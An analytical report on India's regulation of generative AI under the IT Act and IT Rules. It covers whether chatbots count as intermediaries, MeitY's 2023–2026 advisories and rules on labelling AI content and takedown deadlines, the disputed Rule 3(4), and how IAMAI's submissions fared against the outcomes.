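SFLC.in argued that MeitY cannot bring generative AI services under the IT Rules. Its response to the 2025 draft, *Comments on the Draft Amendments to the IT Rules, 2021*, said that ChatGPT, Perplexity and Claude are not intermediaries because they generate content rather than simply host or transmit it. It added that ministry rules cannot widen a definition in an Act of Parliament, so the government would have to amend the IT Act. Agrawal agreed about the limits of MeitY's powers, but thought there were reasonable arguments on both sides about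 whether AI services are intermediaries.

MeitY could not justify duties over the text and images that AI models create by arguing that AI companies are already intermediaries for some records, such as the files that users upload. Agrawal rejected that reasoning when he wrote that Amazon's status as an intermediary for its marketplace could not determine its duties for Rufus.

SFLC.in's objection is strong for chatbots that write their own answers and weaker for image editors and hosting sites. If a court accepted it, AI companies would escape the duties but lose their best argument for safe harbour. Parliament could avoid the problem by placing duties on AI generators whether or not they are intermediaries.

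### The government's position

Officials have become less definite over time. A subcommittee that MeitY set up in November 2023 published a report on AI governance on 6 January 2025, according to the Centre for Internet & Society, a research organisation. The subcommittee observed that companies providing or deploying AI systems cannot claim safe harbour by default, because in many situations they select or modify content. It did not make this a recommendation, and the words "by default" suggest that services that neither select nor modify content could still qualify.

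After more than 2,500 submissions on that draft, a new committee wrote the India AI Governance Guidelines, which MeitY issued on 5 November 2025. The committee thought existing law could deal with many of the risks of AI but, according to Khaitan & Co, it recommended amending the IT Act to clarify how to classify AI systems, how to divide liability between developers, deployers and users, and whether safe harbour extends to AI. Two weeks earlier, MeitY had proposed its labelling rules for intermediaries whose tools generate content, so it was writing duties for AI services as intermediaries while its own committee considered their status unclear.

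The Guidelines also suggested an alternative to the all-or-nothing choice. A government summary, PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), describes obligations and liability that are proportionate to a company's function, the risk and the care it has taken. Agrawal drew on product liability law to propose, similarly, that a developer's liability should depend on whether it took every feasible step to prevent harmful output. Under either approach, a chatbot provider with good safeguards could face less liability than a careless one without having to pretend that it only carries other people's messages.

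In July 2026 the opposition MP Manish Tewari asked the government whether chatbots were intermediaries. He also asked whether it would issue separate guidelines to distinguish AI systems that give access to other people's content from those that create their own, Outlook India reported. Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for IT, replied on 29 July that the IT Act was technology-neutral and that the answer depended on each service's nature and functions. *AI Safe Harbour Rules* quotes no commitment to issue the guidelines.

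Prasada's answer is probably legally correct, but it doesn't help a company that needs to know its position before launching a product. He also said the IT Rules require intermediaries to stop users from creating unlawful AI content. That duty makes most sense if at least some companies offering AI generators are intermediaries.

### The proposed AI law

A separate AI law could settle the matter. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that in April 2026 a new government body, the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group, was preparing to press for a single legal framework covering AI companies, including chatbot developers. In early July, MeitY's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said that existing laws had dealt with the first problems AI raised but that India might need dedicated legislation (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving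 technology raises fresh concerns*). He said drafting would begin in July.

According to the Hindi article *AI पर सख्त नियमों की तैयारी* (Ojha, 2026), the plans included a review of safe harbour and of AI companies' liability. Companies launching new AI services in India might also have to follow a broad risk framework. But a week later, Prasada told Parliament only that any legislation, "if considered necessary", would follow the usual procedure.

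On 8 October, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, promised to publish a consultation paper within 30 days as the basis for AI regulation, and said industry would play a large part in carrying out that regulation (Aryan, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). On 23 October he said that the risks of AI now warranted a law (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026).

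MeitY missed that deadline. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry blamed the delay on recent advances in AI. Until there is a new law or a final court ruling, AI companies have to rely on the IT Act's existing definitions.

### IAMAI's position

IAMAI does not appear to have said publicly whether a generative AI service is an intermediary, including in response to the January 2025 report. It has not yet had a consultation paper on the AI law to answer. Its response to the 2025 labelling draft said the draft defined synthetically generated information too broadly and overlapped with existing laws, according to telecomlive's *IAMAI flags ‘overreach’ risk in draft AI labelling rules*. A company could object to the duties on those grounds whether or not it thought generative AI services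 were intermediaries.

IAMAI has lobbied for AI developers before. Inc42's *IAMAI Flags Concerns Over DPDP Act Clause Impacting AI Model Training* reported that it told MeitY unclear data protection law could hold back AI by restricting access to publicly available personal data. It would therefore probably oppose a law that made developers liable for every output. But its earlier arguments for safe harbour are hard to apply to chatbots. A chatbot provider could hardly say that it does not create the content, as IAMAI said of its members in 2014, or that it has no control over the content, the standard IAMAI set for network operators in 2023.

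IAMAI's members may also want different things. A cloud company that runs other firms' models has a good claim to be an intermediary under the present Act and might not want the Act reopened. A chatbot developer has a weaker claim and more to gain from a new law. News publishers on IAMAI's council, such as Times Internet and India Today, might prefer AI companies to answer for what their models write about the news.

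## What did IAMAI ask for in the AI content rules, and what did it get?

IAMAI commented on MeitY's plans for AI content in January 2024, November 2025 and May 2026. MeitY narrowed its definition of AI content much as IAMAI wanted, but it rejected IAMAI's view that platforms needed no special duties for such content. It also added a much shorter takedown deadline that had not been in the draft.

### The advisories of 2023 and 2024

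On 26 December 2023 MeitY sent some intermediaries an advisory about AI-powered misinformation, including deepfakes. An advisory is a written instruction, not a statute or a formally notified rule. This one told them to comply with Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules, which lists the content that users may not post. According to a government answer in Parliament, officials had also told platforms to match their terms of use to that list and to warn users about it at login.

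The advisory mostly repeated duties that companies already had. In it, MeitY also warned that it would monitor compliance and might amend the rules. Chandrasekhar, the minister of state, sounded more certain, saying that MeitY would follow up with "further amendments to the IT Rules and/or the law", Business Standard reported.

IAMAI responded to that warning by asking MeitY to consult before notifying or amending any law or regulation, according to the newsletter in which it summarised its submission. It also described the steps intermediaries were already taking to comply and their duties to report illegal content. It does not seem to have objected to the advisory itself.

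On 1 March 2024, MeitY issued another advisory, telling platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The advisory did not define terms such as "untested", and the minister's later comments did not match its text, according to IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*. Experts worried that the permission requirement would stifle start-ups.

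Two weeks later MeitY replaced the advisory with one that required neither permission nor status reports. The law firm AZB & Partners presumed that industry concerns were the reason, in *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024). Nachiappan saw the withdrawal as a sign of the government's agility, in *India's Nimble AI Approach* (2024). The withdrawal also supports IAMAI's request for consultation, since companies could have pointed out the undefined terms before the advisory took effect.

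IAMAI does not appear to have responded publicly to either March advisory, so there is little reason to credit it with the reversal. Its January request for consultation on laws and regulations may not have covered the advisories, which are formally neither.

### The October 2025 draft

MeitY did consult on its next proposal, a set of draft amendments to the IT Rules. It published the draft on 22 October 2025 and asked for comments by 6 November, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *Proposed rules for AI generated content amid deepfake concerns* (2025). It later extended the deadline by a week.

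MeitY's draft *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025) introduced the term "synthetically generated information" for any information created or altered with a computer so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". The definition did not mention deception, and it covered text as well as images, audio and video.

Companies whose tools can make such content would have had to label all of it. On an image or video, the label had to cover at least 10% of the visible area, equal to a full-width strip a tenth of the height. For audio, the label had to be audible "during the initial ten percent" of the recording. For an hour-long podcast, that could mean a short notice within the first six minutes or a notice lasting all six.

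Large social media platforms would also have to ask users whether a post was synthetic before publishing it, use technical measures to check the answer, and label the post if it was synthetic. A platform that knowingly let unlabelled synthetic content through would have failed in its due diligence and could lose safe harbour.

Usefully for platforms, the draft also stated that a company would not break the conditions in Section 79(2)(a) or (b) by removing prohibited content after a user's complaint or through its own reasonable efforts. This addressed the worry that moderating content might count as "selecting" it.

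### IAMAI's objections

IAMAI told MeitY in November 2025 that the draft was "unimplementable" (Aryan, *AI content norms unimplementable*). It called the definition "vague and highly subjective" and said it would catch routine editing in journalism, advertising, education and research. Its examples were a colour-corrected photograph and an audio track with the background noise removed, which would seem authentic to most people without misleading them in any way that matters.

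This was a strong objection. If someone used a phone app to remove a yellow tint from a wedding photo, an algorithm would have altered the photo and the result would appear authentic, so the draft would have required the app to put a label over a tenth of it. IAMAI added that the test also worked badly for satire and stylised content, which can be obviously inauthentic without deceiving anyone.

IAMAI also argued that the IT Act, the IT Rules and the penal code already covered synthetic content. It wanted MeitY to treat unlawful content the same way however it was made. This is a good argument against a second set of prohibitions, since a defamatory video is defamatory whether or not it was made with AI, but a weaker one against labels. A realistic AI video of a flood that never happened may break no law and still mislead people, and IAMAI did not point to any existing duty to label it.

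IAMAI's last main objection was that labels were "premature" because the technology was not yet "reliable, interoperable, or privacy-preserving". This applies more to social media platforms than to the companies that make AI tools. A company that runs an image generator can mark the images it produces. A platform that receives an upload often has to guess whether it was made with AI, and a user who wants to deceive people will choose a tool that adds no mark and then lie in the declaration.

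Like IAMAI, the Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry body for data protection, said that the definition was too broad and subjective, that existing rules already let platforms act, and that labelling tools were immature and easy to bypass. But DSCI welcomed labelling in principle. It proposed strong duties for high-risk content, such as realistic impersonations and election manipulation, and lighter ones for satire that people might take as fact. IAMAI, by contrast, asked MeitY not to prescribe any specific measures for synthetic content, according to Aryan's report on its submission.

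### What MeitY changed

MeitY notified the final rules on 10 February 2026, and they came into force ten days later. They narrowed the definition of synthetically generated information. According to SCC Online, it now covers only audio and visual content, so a chatbot's written answers need no label. The content must also appear real and depict a person or event in a way that people are likely to find indistinguishable from the real thing.

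The final rules also exclude routine or good-faith editing that does not materially change the meaning of the content. Their examples include "colour adjustment" and "noise reduction", almost word for word the two that IAMAI gave. Other exclusions cover good-faith preparation of documents and training materials, and changes that only improve accessibility or quality. MeitY said in its FAQs that "not every AI-assisted creation or editing" counts as synthetic, according to India TV's *Good faith AI use exempt as India tightens synthetic content rules* (2026).

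The rules leave some cases uncertain. Removing a tint from a wedding photo is clearly exempt, but changing the colours to make a healthy politician look ill would arguably misrepresent the subject. There is no separate exclusion for satire. A cartoon of a minister falls outside the definition because nobody would mistake it for the minister, but a photorealistic parody probably falls within it and needs a label. If the parody could deceive people about what the minister did, the company whose tool made it may have to block it.

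MeitY dropped the 10% requirement and asked only that labels be prominent. This change matches DSCI's request more closely than IAMAI's, because DSCI criticised "fixed label size", while Aryan's account of IAMAI's submission does not mention size.

MeitY did not accept that labels were premature, and in one respect its final rules are stricter than the draft. The draft required a label or an embedded identifier, while the final rules require both, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026). SCC Online notes that the metadata is required only where technically feasible, which partly addresses the concern about immature technology.

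The final rules also kept the user declarations and a problem in the draft's wording. Large platforms must take "reasonable and proportionate" steps to check declarations, which allows for imperfect detection tools. But they must also ensure that no synthetic content appears without a declaration or label, and no platform can guarantee that with the tools DSCI described.

MeitY also kept the clause confirming that "information" in the existing rules includes synthetic content, as Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content takedown timelines reduced* (2026) reported. IAMAI had argued that an extra clause covering synthetic content across the rules would duplicate existing duties. Under a duty that was not in the draft, companies offering AI tools must now use technical measures to stop people from making unlawful content with them, including non-consensual intimate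 images and false documents.

### The three-hour deadline

The most demanding change for platforms may be the cut in the time they have to remove unlawful content after a court order or government notice, from 36 hours to three. The new deadline applies to all such content, whether or not it is synthetic.

Suppose the restaurant owner from the earlier example gets a court order against the defamatory video, and the order reaches the platform at 11 p.m. on a Monday. The platform would have had until 11 a.m. on Wednesday under the old rule, but now has until 2 a.m. on Tuesday.

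The October draft did not change the 36-hour deadline, so in November IAMAI had no reason to object to a cut. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade body in Washington, said in *India's 2026 AI- and Content-Related Amendments to IT Rules* (2026) that the final rules added substantial duties that were not in the draft, and asked the government to pause them and consult again. CCIA expected platforms to remove lawful content as a precaution. It also objected that the same duties applied to infrastructure providers, model developers and consumer apps, although the first two often cannot see what users produce.

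On 26 February, MeitY also published *Corrigenda* (2026) to fix mistakes in its notification, including a passage that cited India's code of criminal procedure but left out the penal code. The error was minor, but a longer consultation might have caught it.

Officials said they shortened the deadline because 36 hours was too long once content had gone viral, according to Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*. This is persuasive for a deepfake released the night before an election, but less so for a disputed business review, where a few more hours would do little harm and would give the platform time to check whether the notice was lawful.

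MeitY also shortened the deadlines for users' complaints. Platforms now have seven days instead of 15 for general complaints, and two hours for complaints about nudity, impersonation or intimate images shared without consent. But in November 2026 an official told Business Standard that removing most deepfakes and non-consensual images still required a police complaint or a court order. The two-hour rule may not be working well in practice, or the official may have wanted a stronger right for the person in the image.

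Some reports in August 2026 described the February rules as new proposals, although the three-hour takedown deadline had been in force for more than five months. After the government issued a statement about its work on deepfakes on 6 August, IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026) correctly reported that intermediaries "are now required" to act within three hours. The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026) presented the deadline as a proposal, and Singh wrote that the current limit was still 36 hours.

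### Rule 3(4) and continuous labels

MeitY proposed new rules on 30 March 2026. The most disputed was Rule 3(4), which would make safe harbour conditional on obeying the ministry's advisories, clarifications, standard operating procedures, codes of practice, guidelines and other directions. According to the text quoted in Chambers' *India tightens oversight on AI generated content under IT Rules*, compliance with any such document "shall form part of the due diligence obligations of the intermediary".

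Under the rule, a direction would have to be in writing, state its legal basis and be consistent with the IT Act and the IT Rules (JSA, 2026). A company could go to a High Court to challenge a direction that went too far. But if it ignored the direction and then lost the case, it might have been without safe harbour in the meantime, so many companies would probably comply first.

In March 2024, MeitY issued an advisory telling platforms to seek permission for under-tested models. Lawyers could debate whether the advisory was binding. Had Rule 3(4) been in force, a platform that launched such a model without permission in the two weeks before MeitY dropped the requirement would have risked losing its safe harbour. Its best defence would have been that nothing in the IT Act requires permission.

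IAMAI asked MeitY in May 2026 to withdraw Rule 3(4), according to the news site NewsBytes. The submission does not appear to be public. IAMAI reportedly objected that binding advisories would bypass Parliament. Under the IT Act, the government must lay every rule before both Houses, which can amend or annul it. Advisories do not go through this process, and MeitY can issue them without consulting anyone. Rule 3(4) would also undermine what IAMAI asked for in January 2024, because MeitY could consult on its rules and then add to them through advisories.

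Civil society groups made the same legal objection. In a statement published by NewsClick (2026), the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, said that MeitY should pursue its aims through "parliamentary legislation rather than subordinate instruments". Comments carried by The Wire argued that informal executive instructions should not determine a platform's liability, and that the rule did not conform to the IT Act's rule-making provisions. They called on MeitY to withdraw the rule entirely. Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) criticised the draft for making safe harbour depend on a range of executive instructions instead of a court order or government notification.

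Parliament would have a chance to reject Rule 3(4) itself, but by letting it stand, Parliament would be accepting directions that nobody had yet written. The requirement that each direction be consistent with the Act is a stronger safeguard, since it should stop MeitY from inventing wholly new duties. Its strength depends on how broadly MeitY reads the Act, and many of the duties in the IT Rules are vague enough to support quite different directions.

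MeitY said its purpose was to "strengthen compliance with clarifications, advisories and directions", as quoted in SFLC.in's *Initial Statement on the Draft Information Technology* (2026). It also called the amendments "clarificatory and procedural", but Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) disputed this. There is a reasonable practical case for the rule. The labelling rules took four months from draft to enforcement, and a new kind of AI fraud can spread much faster. Clear written guidance can also help companies that don't know what a vague duty requires. But guidance can do this without being binding, and MeitY could act quickly by issuing temporary directions that expire unless it turns them into rules.

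DSCI, another industry body, took a different position from IAMAI. It said it broadly supported the intent behind the amendments, though it had concerns about the compliance burden and safe harbour.

On 21 April, during the consultation, MeitY also amended the draft to require that AI labels on visual content stay clearly visible for the content's whole duration, and moved the deadline for comments to 7 May, according to exchange4media's *IT Rules 2021 amendments* (2026). The requirement would replace the "prominent" standard that MeitY had adopted two months earlier, as Outlook Money's *Tighter norms* (2026) explains. A continuous label has an advantage over a notice in the opening seconds, which disappears when someone shares a clip from the middle. But it would also remove some of the flexibility that companies gained when MeitY dropped the 10% rule. It is unclear whether IAMAI commented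 on this change.

S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, met platforms and civil society groups on 7 April and called the ministry "open-minded", according to Rediff's *IT Rule Changes*. By August MeitY seemed less inclined to give way on Rule 3(4). An official said the ministry might notify the rule separately from the rest of the package, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). MeitY does not appear to have done so by early December.

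The government has continued to issue advisories in the meantime. One reported on 2 December asks platforms to share government takedown notices with the affected users, including the action taken and the alleged violation, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). It does not cover blocking orders, which are issued under a separate power in Section 69A of the IT Act. The advisory would help users contest notices they might otherwise never see, and Rule 3(4) would give platforms a stronger reason to follow it. But the rule would also give them a stronger reason to follow an advisory as poorly drafted as the one of March 2024.

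### Requests and outcomes

The table compares IAMAI's requests with what MeitY had done by early December 2026. Other bodies made similar requests, so a match does not show that IAMAI caused the change.

| IAMAI's request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| January 2024: consult before changing laws or rules | Partly met. MeitY consulted on the drafts of October 2025 and March 2026, but not on the three-hour deadline. |
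| November 2025: do not treat routine editing as synthetic content | Met. The final rules exclude good-faith edits, including colour adjustment and noise reduction. DSCI also wanted harmless edits treated differently. |
| November 2025: fix the vague and subjective definition | Partly met. The definition now covers only realistic audio and visual content, but it still depends on how people are likely to perceive it. |
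| November 2025: rely on existing law and stay technology-neutral | Not met. MeitY kept the AI-specific duties and added a duty to prevent unlawful AI content. |
| November 2025: do not require labels yet | Not met. MeitY dropped the 10% size rule but kept mandatory labels, and in April 2026 it went on to propose continuous ones. |
| May 2026: withdraw Rule 3(4) | Undecided. MeitY has neither withdrawn the rule nor, apparently, notified it. |
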